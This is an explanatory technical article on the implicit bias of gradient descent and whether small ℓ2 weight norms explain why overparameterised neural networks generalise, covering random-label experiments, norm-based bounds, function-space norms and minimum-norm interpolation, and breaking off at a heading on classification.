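# Implicit bias of gradient descent and the ℓ2 norm as an explanation of generalisation in neural networks

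## Why networks that can memorise their data still generalise, and the terms needed

Modern neural networks usually have enough adjustable numbers, called weights, to memorise their training data, yet they often predict well on new data. Gradient descent, the standard method for training them, tends to end at some solutions rather than others when many fit the training data equally well. This tendency is called its implicit bias. One proposed explanation for the good predictions is that gradient descent tends to end at solutions with small weights, and that small weights go together with good predictions. Theorists have proved both parts of this explanation for simple linear models, but researchers still argue about each of them for neural networks.

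### Training, test error and the generalisation gap

A neural network is a function f_θ(x) that turns an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, into one or more scores. The vector θ contains the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The training set consists of n examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each pairing an input with its correct label.

A loss L(θ) measures how badly the network fits those examples. When the network predicts a number, L is usually the squared loss, the average of (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². When it sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a common choice is the logistic loss, the average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f_θ(xᵢ))). Each term in this average shrinks as the score f_θ(xᵢ) moves further towards the correct side of zero.

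Gradient descent starts from some initial weights, typically small random numbers, and repeats the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ).

Here ∇L is the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. Practitioners mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Theorists often prefer gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, because it is easier to analyse.

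In classification, the training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and the test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error, so a network with 0% training error and 14% test error has a gap of 14 percentage points. A network can have a small gap and still perform badly, since one that guesses at random has a gap of about zero.

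### Many solutions, one training set

A model is overparameterised when it has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit the training data exactly. The smallest case has two weights and one training example. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the example be the input (1, 2) with label 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example exactly, since any pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 does. A set of weights that fits the training data exactly is called an interpolating solution.

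The weight vectors (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−5, 5) all have zero training loss, but they predict 5, 1 and −5 for the new input (1, 0). The training data therefore gives no reason to prefer one over another.

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the training data exactly, so something else must determine which solution training reaches. Explicit regularisation changes the training objective. Weight decay, its best-known form, adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights to the loss, which gives a slightly worse fit in return for smaller weights. Implicit bias is the tendency of the training algorithm itself to reach one exact fit rather than another, without any added penalty.

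In the example, gradient descent from (0, 0) with small steps ends at (1, 2). Every gradient is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the weights stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). The ℓ2 norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the parameter norm ‖θ‖ is the length of all the network's weights taken as one vector. The solution (1, 2) has norm 2.24, the smallest of any exact fit, compared with 5 for (5, 0) and 7.07 for (−5, 5). The smallest solution can still be wrong on new inputs. If the true rule is y = 5x₁, for example, the correct weights are (5, 0).

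### The random-label experiments

An older answer to the tie problem was to avoid it by keeping the number of weights small. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this cannot be why large networks succeed. They trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They then replaced every training label with a random one and retrained the networks with the same settings. The random labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them.

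The networks fitted them anyway. The results below are for training without explicit regularisation. All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the real labels.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
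| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With ten classes, random guessing scores about 10%, so the small Inception network has a gap between training and test accuracy of about 14 points on real labels and about 90 on random ones. The architecture, the number of weights and the training method are the same in both runs, so they cannot explain the difference. Similarly, in the first column of accuracies, the network with the most weights is among the worst on new images, and the two convolutional networks beat both fully connected ones by a wide margin.

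On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any tuning for the purpose. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. When only a fraction of the labels was random, the networks still reached zero training error, and test error rose steadily as that fraction grew. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs with d numbers each. For 50,000 images with 2,352 numbers each, that comes to 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has.

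Explicit regularisation alone does not explain why these networks generalise either. Weight decay together with random cropping, which trains the network on shifted cut-outs of each image, raised the small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. Regularisation helped much more on ImageNet, where the network scored 77.84% with all its regularisers and 59.80% without them, but even the lower score is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

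These numbers are a problem for uniform convergence, the main tool of classical learning theory, which guarantees that training and test error are close for every function in a set at once. The guarantee has to cover the whole set because training chooses a function using the same data used to measure training error. If a network can fit any labels on 50,000 images, some setting of its weights classifies 25,000 of them correctly and the rest incorrectly. When the first 25,000 are the training set, that setting has zero training error but fails on all the other images, so a guarantee that covers it must allow for a gap of nearly 100 percentage points. Theorists call such a guarantee vacuous. Guarantees based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random plus and minus signs, are vacuous for the same reason.

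For gradient descent to explain why these networks generalise, it must end at simple functions when the labels allow it and at complicated ones when they do not. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why it cannot always end in one small, simple subset of the functions the network can express. If it did, training error on random labels would be high, and it is not.

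Attri and Guth (2026) repeated the experiment in *Memorization in image classification*, training 20 convolutional networks from different random starts in each condition. Networks trained on the same random labels came to agree almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed on unseen ones, and the disagreement grew as each network put more probability on its own answer. Networks trained on real labels disagreed little on either set of images. Attri and Guth suggest that networks use no inductive bias, meaning no preference among fits, when they memorise.

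That reading may be too strong, because a preference for solutions near the starting point would also produce disagreement. In the two-weight model, for example, gradient descent started at (2, −1) ends at (3, 1) instead of (1, 2). The experiment does establish that fitting the training data leaves much undetermined, and that with real labels the undetermined part is much the same each time.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise exactly and still describe structured data sensibly if the penalty on its coefficients grows with the degree of the term. On this view, the ability to memorise is harmless when it comes with a preference for simple solutions. This supports the general idea of the implicit-bias explanation, but not the ℓ2 norm in particular. Wilson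 regards the plain version of the penalty, which treats all coefficients alike, as a poor choice for the polynomial.

Larger models can generalise better. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that as a model gains weights, its test error falls, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit the training data, and then falls again. They named this pattern double descent and attributed the second fall to larger models containing exact fits of smaller norm. However, the peak generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025).

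### Margins and homogeneous networks

Defining "small weights" more carefully for classification requires the margin of a training example, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes. If a network gives a cat picture 7 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", the highest-scoring wrong class, the margin is 3. If the margin is negative, the network misclassifies the example. With two classes and a single score, the margin is y·f_θ(x).

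A network can enlarge its margins by scaling up its weights, without improving. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L, for some fixed L. The standard example uses ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For example, if f(x) = v·max(0, u·x) with u = 3 and v = 2, the output at x = 1 is 6. Doubling both weights gives 24, four times as much, so L = 2. For a plain ReLU network, L is the number of layers.

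Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that ReLU networks lose the property if they have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, or bias terms (added constants) beyond the first hidden layer. Many networks used in practice have one or the other.

In a three-layer homogeneous network, multiplying all weights by 10 multiplies every margin by 1,000 but changes no prediction. The normalised margin γ, the smallest training margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, does not change under this rescaling. Rescaling the weights so that the smallest training margin is 1 gives them a norm of γ^(−1/L), so a larger γ means a smaller norm.

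This definition is necessary because of the logistic loss, which never reaches zero at finite weights. Once a homogeneous network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further, and under gradient flow the weights then grow without limit. A "low-norm solution" in classification therefore means a direction of the weights that achieves a given margin with a small norm.

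### The two-step argument

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, suggested that training might carry a hidden preference for low-norm networks, after they had seen test error keep falling in networks wider than the data required. Later work turned the suggestion into an argument with two steps:

1. Among the solutions that fit the training data, gradient descent ends at one with a low norm or, in classification, a large normalised margin.
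2. Low-norm solutions generalise, because learning theory can bound the generalisation gap in terms of the norm, or of the norm and the margin, instead of the number of weights.

For linear models, as Vardi recounts, the first step is a theorem and the second follows from standard bounds. These bounds apply to the set of all functions whose norm is below some limit, rather than to a single function. They are useful only if that set is small enough to be simple and still contains a function that fits the data. The argument is therefore consistent with the random-label experiments only if real labels can be fitted with a low norm and random labels require a higher one.

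Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the second step the weaker one. They argue that calling a low-norm function "simple" relies on theorems about sets of functions rather than single functions, and that there must still be a reason to expect low-norm functions to suit the data at hand. The same problem arises in the two-weight model when the true rule is y = 5x₁.

Zhang and colleagues doubted that a small norm was enough to explain generalisation. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the minimum-norm fit of a linear method had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. This is not quite a fair test of the hypothesis, because the two norms are of weights on different features, but it shows that a model with a smaller norm does not always have a lower test error.

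There are three stronger objections to this explanation. First, the bias may not be towards low norm at all. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) proves that on some problems of filling in the missing entries of a matrix, gradient flow can drive every norm of the matrix towards infinity. Second, bounds over low-norm sets may be unable to explain generalisation. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs cases where gradient descent generalises well but uniform convergence guarantees almost nothing, even over only the functions that gradient descent returns. Third, gradient descent may not be needed. Under the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalise take up most of the space of weights that fit the data, so drawing weights at random until a draw fits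 would work about as well. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tests this on small networks.

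## The case for weight size as the measure of complexity

Researchers proposed weight size as a measure of complexity well before deep learning became common. Bartlett (1998) argued in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* that when a large network fits its training data with small weights, its test error depends on the size of the weights rather than their number.

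### Bartlett's bound

Theory at the time, however, relied on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. The known bounds on the VC dimension of neural networks grew at least as fast as the number of weights. A guarantee on test error therefore seemed to require at least as many examples as weights, yet networks often did well with far fewer.

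A conference version of the work, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, sets out the argument. Bartlett considered the size of a network's scores as well as their sign. Suppose a network trained to output +1 or −1 has an average squared error of 0.01 on the training set. Any example whose score has the wrong sign or lies within 0.5 of zero has a squared error of at least 0.25, so at most 4% of the examples can be of this kind. The rest have a margin of at least 0.5.

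Bartlett then replaced the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which a set of functions can produce every pattern of high and low outputs, with each output above or below a threshold by at least a fixed amount γ. Small weights limit how much a network's outputs can vary, so this dimension can stay finite even when the number of hidden units is unlimited.

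For a network of L layers with sigmoid units, which squash their input into a bounded range, Bartlett's result bounds the test error by the sum of two terms. One is the share of training examples with a margin below γ. For fixed γ, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the other is proportional to

(cA)^(L(L+1)/2) · √(log d / n),

where d is the number of inputs, n is the number of training examples and c is a constant. A is a cap on the sum of the absolute weights entering any one unit. The number of hidden units does not appear. Bartlett saw this as support for weight decay and for early stopping, which means ending training before the training error has stopped falling. Both keep the weights small.

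The bound is very sensitive to A. In a two-layer network, doubling A multiplies the second term by 8, and offsetting this takes 64 times as many examples. With five layers, doubling A multiplies the term by 32,768. According to *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), controlling the norm in ReLU regression removes the width from the statistical bound but still leaves a factor that depends on depth.

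Bartlett's A also differs from the parameter norm ‖θ‖ because it is an ℓ1 norm, a sum of absolute values, and applies to one unit at a time. His intuition does not carry over directly to modern networks. A sigmoid unit with small weights operates on the nearly straight middle part of its curve, so a network of such units behaves much like a linear model, but a ReLU unit has a corner at zero no matter how small its weights are.

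### Wider networks with lower test error

Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether the number of weights controls complexity. They trained networks with one hidden layer of H ReLU units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, after shrinking every image to 100 pixels. Each hidden unit has 110 weights, 100 from the pixels and 10 to the class scores. The training sets had 50,000 images for MNIST and 40,000 for CIFAR-10. They ran stochastic gradient descent to convergence, without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation.

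On MNIST, 32 hidden units, or 3,520 weights, were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling in wider networks, and it did not rise even in networks with more weights than training examples, which on MNIST means more than 454 hidden units. If the number of weights determined complexity, test error should have risen, because the extra units could no longer improve the fit to the training data. Batch conjugate gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step, gave almost identical results, so the randomness of stochastic gradient descent was not the cause.

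Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks generalise better only because they can get closer to the true rule. They trained a small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, on all the images, including the test images, and then changed every label to match that network's prediction. A network of that size can represent the new labels exactly, so a wider one cannot get any closer to the true rule. Test error still fell as they added hidden units beyond the number needed for zero training error.

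They next randomised 5% of these labels to see whether wide networks would use their spare capacity to fit the errors and do worse. The wide networks did not overfit significantly, and test error again fell with width. Weight decay, tuned on separate validation images, improved results only slightly on the original labels. These variations used just 2,000 training images each, with results averaged over five runs.

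The experiments show that width does not limit complexity, but they do not show that the norm does. The argument for the norm came afterwards, from analogy and theory. Neyshabur and colleagues wrote that they did not know what the hidden measure of complexity was. They also asserted that most exact fits of a large network would overfit badly, so training must be selecting unusual ones. They did not test the first claim, which the volume hypothesis rejects.

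Neyshabur and colleagues had a further reason to doubt that small size explains learning. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn every labelling that a small network can reproduce perfectly, even by fitting a much larger network. The existence of a small network that fits a task therefore doesn't explain why the task can be learned. They hoped that the existence of a low-norm network might explain it.

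### The analogy with matrix factorisation

Without the ReLU, a two-layer network computes Wx, where W = VUᵀ. The columns of U hold the weights into the hidden units, and the columns of V hold the weights out of them. With H hidden units, the rank of W (the number of independent directions in its output) is at most H, so limiting the network's width limits the rank of W.

Limiting the size of the weights does something else. Neyshabur and colleagues used the identity

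‖W‖_tr = min ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²), over all U and V with VUᵀ = W,

where ‖U‖² is the sum of the squared entries of U. The left-hand side is the trace norm, also called the nuclear norm. It is the sum of the singular values of W, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches each of its main directions.

A matrix with 4 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank 2 and trace norm 4.1. Replacing the 0.1 with zero lowers the rank to 1 but the trace norm only to 4. The rank counts a weak direction the same as a strong one, while the trace norm counts each direction in proportion to its strength. A low trace norm therefore allows many factors as long as their combined influence is limited, which Neyshabur and colleagues considered more realistic for many kinds of data.

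The trace norm is also easier to work with because it is convex, so any local minimum of a convex loss with a trace-norm penalty is also a global one. If U and V have enough columns, local search over their entries can reach that minimum. With a strict limit on rank, bad local minima are common. Extra hidden units in this model serve only to approximate a model of unlimited width, and adding them generally improves predictions. This resembles the results of the width experiments on ReLU networks.

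The identity concerns the smallest possible weights. It does not show that gradient descent finds them without a penalty, and Razin and Cohen's result on matrix completion is evidence against this.

### Why an ℓ2 penalty on both layers is an ℓ1 penalty on one

Neyshabur and colleagues proved a similar identity for ReLU networks. Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output,

f(x) = Σₕ vₕ max(0, uₕ·x),

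where uₕ is the vector of weights into hidden unit h and vₕ is the weight out of it. Weight decay on both layers adds a multiple of ½Σₕ(‖uₕ‖² + vₕ²) to the loss. The theorem states that minimising this penalised loss is equivalent to minimising the loss plus the same multiple of Σₕ|vₕ|, with every ‖uₕ‖ at most 1.

The proof uses the fact that the ReLU satisfies max(0, c·z) = c·max(0, z) for any c > 0. Multiplying a unit's input weights by c and dividing its output weight by c therefore leaves the function unchanged but changes the penalty.

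The argument also uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, ½(a² + b²) ≥ ab, which follows from (a − b)² ≥ 0. Setting a = ‖u‖ and b = |v| shows that a unit's penalty is at least ‖u‖·|v|, a product that rescaling does not change. The penalty equals this product exactly when ‖u‖ = |v|, which rescaling with c = √(|v|/‖u‖) achieves.

A unit with input weight 4 and output weight 1 computes 1·max(0, 4x) and has an ℓ2 penalty of ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. Multiplying the input weight by c = ½ and dividing the output weight by c makes both weights 2. The unit then computes 2·max(0, 2x), which is the same function, but its penalty is ½(4 + 4) = 4, the lowest that any such rescaling can give.

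The smallest penalty that rescaling can give a whole network is therefore Σₕ‖uₕ‖·|vₕ|. If we then rescale every hidden unit so that its input weights have length 1, the whole product moves into the output weight. In the example, the input weight becomes 1 and the output weight becomes 4. The smallest penalty is thus the sum of the absolute output weights, which is their ℓ1 norm.

When a network has more units than it needs, an ℓ2 penalty on the output weights alone favours spreading a function over many units, while an ℓ1 penalty does not. For example, replacing a unit of output weight 1 with ten copies of output weight 0.1 leaves the function and the ℓ1 norm unchanged, but reduces the sum of squared output weights from 1 to 0.1.

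For n training examples, the ℓ1 problem always has a minimiser with at most n + 1 units. Weight decay therefore leads to the same minimum in any network with more than n hidden units as in one of infinite width.

A network's parameter norm can still overstate the complexity of its function, as the 8.5 in the example does. The path norm, which researchers also measure in trained networks, avoids this because rescaling a unit does not change its value.

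### What a small norm means for the function

The function norm is the smallest weight size with which an architecture can represent a given function. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (Savarese, Evron and colleagues, 2019) derives it exactly for two-layer ReLU networks of unlimited width with one input. The paper's measure of weight size excludes the bias terms, so the position of a unit's corner does not affect it.

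After rescaling, each hidden unit is a hinge, flat on one side of its corner and with slope 1 or −1 on the other. An output weight v makes the slope of the whole function change by v at that corner. The output weights must supply every change of slope in f, so their absolute values add up to at least the total change, ∫|f″(x)|dx. Savarese and colleagues proved that the exact cost is

max( ∫|f″(x)|dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

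The second term adds the slopes at the far left and far right, and it matters only for functions that are steep and nearly straight. The line f(x) = x never changes slope, but its complexity is 2 because the network needs two hinges to represent it, max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Many later analyses remove the second term by adding a linear term to the network and leaving its weights unpenalised.

The weight size needed to represent a function does not depend on the number of units. The function |x| needs two units and a weight size of 2. If a smooth parabolic arc between −1 and 1 replaces its corner, the weight size is still 2 because the slope still goes from −1 to 1, although an exact copy now needs infinitely many units. Sharp features need large weights. A triangular spike of height 1 that rises over a distance ε and falls over the same distance needs a weight size of 4/ε, which is 4 for a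 spike of width 2 and 400 for one a hundred times narrower.

With several inputs, each hidden unit bends the function along a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface in three. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, showed that the cost adds up the bending over all hyperplanes. For a smooth function that fades to zero and has an odd number d of inputs, it can be computed in three steps:

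1. Integrate the function over every hyperplane. This is its Radon transform, which medical scanners also use.
2. Differentiate the result d + 1 times as the hyperplane slides along its perpendicular.
3. Add up the absolute values over all positions and directions, and multiply by a constant that depends on d.

In one dimension a hyperplane is a single point, and the formula reduces to ∫|f″(x)|dx. The formula uses d + 1 derivatives, so a function with more inputs generally has to be smoother for the result to be finite. For example, the bump that equals (1 − r²)² up to distance r = 1 from the centre and zero beyond it gives a finite result with three inputs and an infinite one with five.

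Shrinking any bump to width ε multiplies the weight size needed to represent it by 1/ε, as in one dimension. Ongie and colleagues point out that this helps generalisation, because otherwise the smallest weights that fit the data would produce a narrow spike at each data point.

The weight norm needed to represent a function also depends on the architecture. Ongie and colleagues consider a pyramid over two or more inputs, max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|). No two-layer ReLU network can represent it with a finite norm, however wide, but a three-layer network with a finite number of units represents it exactly. Calling a function "simple" in this sense therefore requires specifying the depth. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) extends the analysis of function norms to ReLU networks of any depth with weight decay.

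### Finding a few relevant directions

The ℓ1 form of the cost gives neural networks an advantage over kernel methods. In this setting, a kernel method means drawing very many hidden units at random and training only the output weights, with an ℓ2 penalty. Bach (2014) compared the two in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* and called the ℓ1 form of the cost the variation norm.

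Suppose the inputs have 100 coordinates but the label depends on only one unknown direction w, for instance as max(0, w·x). A network that can train its hidden units can point one of them along w and represent the label with a norm of 1. A kernel method has fixed hidden units pointing in all directions, and hardly any of them lie close to w, so it has to combine many units that point elsewhere. Its ℓ2 penalty also favours spreading the weight across units. In general, a single ReLU unit has infinite norm in the kernel's function space.

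Bach used this difference to bound how much worse each method can be than the best possible predictor. The table gives the rates for ReLU units, without constants and logarithmic factors.

| What the correct answer depends on | Variation norm (trained hidden units) | Kernel norm (fixed random hidden units) |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of the d inputs | d^(1/2) n^(−1/2) | d n^(−1/2) |
| A sum of k ReLU units | k d^(1/2) n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/(d+3)) |
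| Any function, with limited slope, of s unknown directions | d^(1/2) n^(−1/(s+3)) | n^(−1/(d+3)) |
| Any function of all d inputs with limited slope | n^(−1/(d+3)) | n^(−1/(d+3)) |

With 100 inputs and one relevant direction, halving the bound takes 2⁴ = 16 times as many examples for the variation norm and 2¹⁰³, or about 10³¹, times as many for the kernel. These are upper bounds, so the table alone does not prove that a kernel method must do this badly. When the function has no hidden structure, as in the last row, training the hidden units brings no gain.

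The function norm of a two-layer ReLU network is not the norm of any kernel, so a different kernel would not remove the difference. Every kernel norm obeys the parallelogram law, ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖². Ongie and colleagues consider two ReLU units that point in different directions. Each has function norm 1, and both their sum and their difference have norm 2, so the left-hand side is 8 and the right-hand side is 4.

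The advantage belongs to the solution with the smallest norm, which may be hard to find. Bach's method adds one hidden unit at a time, and choosing the best ReLU unit is NP-hard. He found no algorithm that provably keeps the good rates and runs in polynomial time. The theory shows what a low-norm network could achieve, but leaves open whether gradient descent finds one.

### Minimum-norm fits to clean data

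In one dimension, the fits of smallest norm can be described completely. Savarese and colleagues showed that one of them always joins neighbouring data points with straight lines, with suitable slopes at the two ends. There are usually others. They trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, with very light weight decay. Both reached the smallest possible weight size, 4.35, but computed different functions.

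Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, described the whole set of minimum-norm fits for networks with a free linear term and no penalty on bias terms. The data bend upwards at a point if the line to the next point has a greater slope than the line from the previous point, and downwards if it has a smaller slope. Between two neighbouring points where the data bend in opposite directions, every minimum-norm fit is a straight line. Where the data bend upwards at both points, the fit between them can be any convex curve that keeps the total change of slope at its minimum. The curve lies on or below the straight line joining the two points, and on or above the extensions of the lines on either side. Where the data bend downwards at both points, the curve is concave and these bounds are reversed.

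The points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) lie on y = x². The lines joining neighbouring points have slopes 1, 3 and 5, so the data bend upwards at x = 1 and x = 2. At x = 1.5, the line joining the middle two points has height 2.5, and the other two lines, when extended, meet at height 1.5. A minimum-norm fit can take any value from 1.5 to 2.5 there, and the true value is 2.25.

This description gives a bound on the fit's error. A minimum-norm fit is never steeper than the steepest line between neighbouring data points, so if the labels come from a function whose slope never exceeds K, the fit's slope never exceeds K either. With m evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, every input is within 1/m of a data point. Over that distance the true function and the fit can each change by at most K/m, so they differ by at most 2K/m. For K = 1 and 100 points, the error is at most 0.02 everywhere.

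Hanin proved that no method using only the data and the limit on the slope can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee covers every minimum-norm fit, and with randomly placed points it worsens only by a factor of about log m. But joining the points with straight lines achieves the same guarantee, so in one dimension a small norm does little more than rule out wild behaviour between the points. For more general shallow networks, *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds on the error as noise-free data points become denser.

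Hanin did not study training, and left open whether gradient descent with vanishing weight decay reaches a minimum-norm fit. He cites earlier work that arrived at the same set of functions using stochastic gradient descent with random noise added to the labels.

Including the bias terms in the penalty changes which fit is chosen. Boursier and Flammarion (2023) showed in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* that the penalty then becomes ∫√(1 + x²)·|f″(x)|dx, so a change of slope adds more to it the further it is from x = 0. Only one minimum-norm fit remains, and under certain conditions on the data no other exact fit has fewer corners. In the example above, connecting the points with straight lines requires two corners of size 2, at x = 1 and x = 2, and gives a penalty of 7.30. A single corner of size 4 at x = 1.5 gives 7.21, so the minimum-norm fit is the one that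 dips to 1.5.

Boursier and Flammarion consider the norm that includes bias terms closer to real training, because gradient descent updates bias terms in the same way as other weights. They add that the implicit bias towards this norm is "not systematic", and that in some examples training favours a different quantity.

Penalties other than the ℓ2 norm can also favour few corners. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Nakhleh and Nowak, who proved that minimising a suitable ℓp penalty, with p below 1, gives exact fits with the fewest units.

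### Minimum-norm fits to noisy data

A fit with few corners can predict very badly when the labels contain errors. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2023), in *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, studied the minimum-norm exact fit to random inputs between 0 and 1, with labels equal to a true function plus random noise. Their norm included the bias terms, and they allowed a linear term that did not count towards it.

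Joining the data points with straight lines works tolerably well on noisy data. Between two neighbouring points, the line stays between their labels, so its error is at most a constant multiple of the noise. Researchers call this tempered overfitting. They call overfitting benign if the error falls to the lowest possible level as the amount of data grows, and catastrophic if the error grows without limit.

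The minimum-norm fit can overshoot the labels. Suppose four neighbouring points are (0.40, 0), (0.41, 1), (0.51, 1) and (0.52, 0), and the data bend upwards at the two outer points. Joining the dots gives a flat top at height 1. The minimum-norm fit uses one corner fewer by extending the steep lines on both sides until they meet at x = 0.46 and height 6, although no label in the group is above 1. The height of such a spike is roughly proportional to the middle gap divided by the larger of the two outer gaps, so the worst spikes arise when the points within each outer pair are very close together.

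Joshi and colleagues proved that the damage depends on how one measures error and on how the inputs are spaced.

| Exact fit | Spacing of inputs | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the dots | Random | Tempered | Tempered |
| Minimum norm | Random | Tempered with high probability, but infinite on average | Catastrophic |
| Minimum norm | Even | Tempered | Tempered |

Absolute and squared error behave differently because of how often high spikes occur. Each time the larger outer gap halves, the spike doubles in height, while the chance that both outer gaps are so short falls to about a quarter. Each halving therefore adds about half as much to the average absolute error as the previous one, so the total is finite. The squared height grows fourfold, which offsets the falling chance, so each halving adds about the same amount to the average squared error and the total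 grows without limit.

The average absolute error is infinite for another reason. At either end of the data, the fit extends the line through the last two points to the edge of the interval. This line is extremely steep in the rare samples where those two points have almost the same input. When the points are evenly spaced, a spike can at most double the height the fit would otherwise have.

These results are for regression. In classification, only the sign of the output counts, so the height of a spike hardly matters. Joshi and colleagues report that Kornowski and colleagues found tempered overfitting in classification. Neyshabur and colleagues' networks, which tolerated 5% random labels, were also classifiers.

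The failure in regression comes from minimising the norm while fitting noisy labels exactly. If training instead balances the fit against the norm, as well-tuned weight decay does, the error converges to the lowest possible level as the amount of data grows, under mild assumptions. Training without a penalty does not have this guarantee. Joshi and colleagues note that Shevchenko and colleagues observed similar spikes in functions that gradient descent reached.

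## From gradient descent to a generalisation bound in linear models

A linear model predicts w·x, the sum of the input's entries weighted by w. For such models, both steps of the argument are theorems.

### Regression: gradient descent ends at the nearest exact fit

The squared loss on n training examples has the gradient

∇L(w) = (2/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Each example contributes its input xᵢ to the gradient, multiplied by a number proportional to the model's current error on that example. Every step therefore changes the weights by a linear combination of the training inputs, so the component of the weights perpendicular to all of those inputs never changes during training.

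Suppose gradient descent starts at w₀ and converges to the exact fit ŵ, and let w be any other exact fit. Both make the same prediction on every training input, so w − ŵ is perpendicular to every xᵢ. The path from w₀ to ŵ is a combination of the xᵢ, so it is perpendicular to w − ŵ. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖w − w₀‖² = ‖ŵ − w₀‖² + ‖w − ŵ‖².

ŵ is therefore the exact fit closest to the starting point. If the starting point is zero, ŵ is the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

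In the two-weight model with the single input (1, 2) and label 5, each gradient descent step of size 0.05 adds 0.1 × (5 − prediction) × (1, 2) to the weights. Starting from (0, 0), the first step gives weights (0.5, 1), which predict 2.5, and the second gives (0.75, 1.5), which predict 3.75. The error halves with each step, and the weights approach (1, 2).

From (3, 0) the weights have the form (3 + a, 2a), which predicts 3 + 5a. The prediction is 5 when a = 0.4, so gradient descent ends at (3.4, 0.8). This solution has norm 3.49, well above the minimum of 2.24, but it lies only 0.89 from the start, whereas (1, 2) lies 2.83 away. For the new input (1, 0), the solution (1, 2) predicts 1 and (3.4, 0.8) predicts 3.4. In regression, gradient descent ends at a small solution only if it starts from small weights.

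The minimum-norm solution is also given by Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of X are the training inputs, provided no input is a linear combination of the others. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, shows that gradient descent approaches this solution exponentially fast. With the largest step size his analysis allows, the slowest-shrinking part of the error is multiplied by 1 − r at each step, where r is the ratio of the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. For r = 0.01, about 460 steps reduce that part a hundredfold.

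Stochastic gradient descent also moves only along training inputs, so it has the same bias when it converges. Other algorithms, such as coordinate descent, can reach different solutions. At each step, coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. In the two-weight model, this is always the second weight, because the gradient is a multiple of (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0), coordinate descent ends at (0, 2.5), which has a larger ℓ2 norm than (1, 2) but a smaller ℓ1 norm (2.5 instead of 3).

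### Classification: why the weights grow without limit

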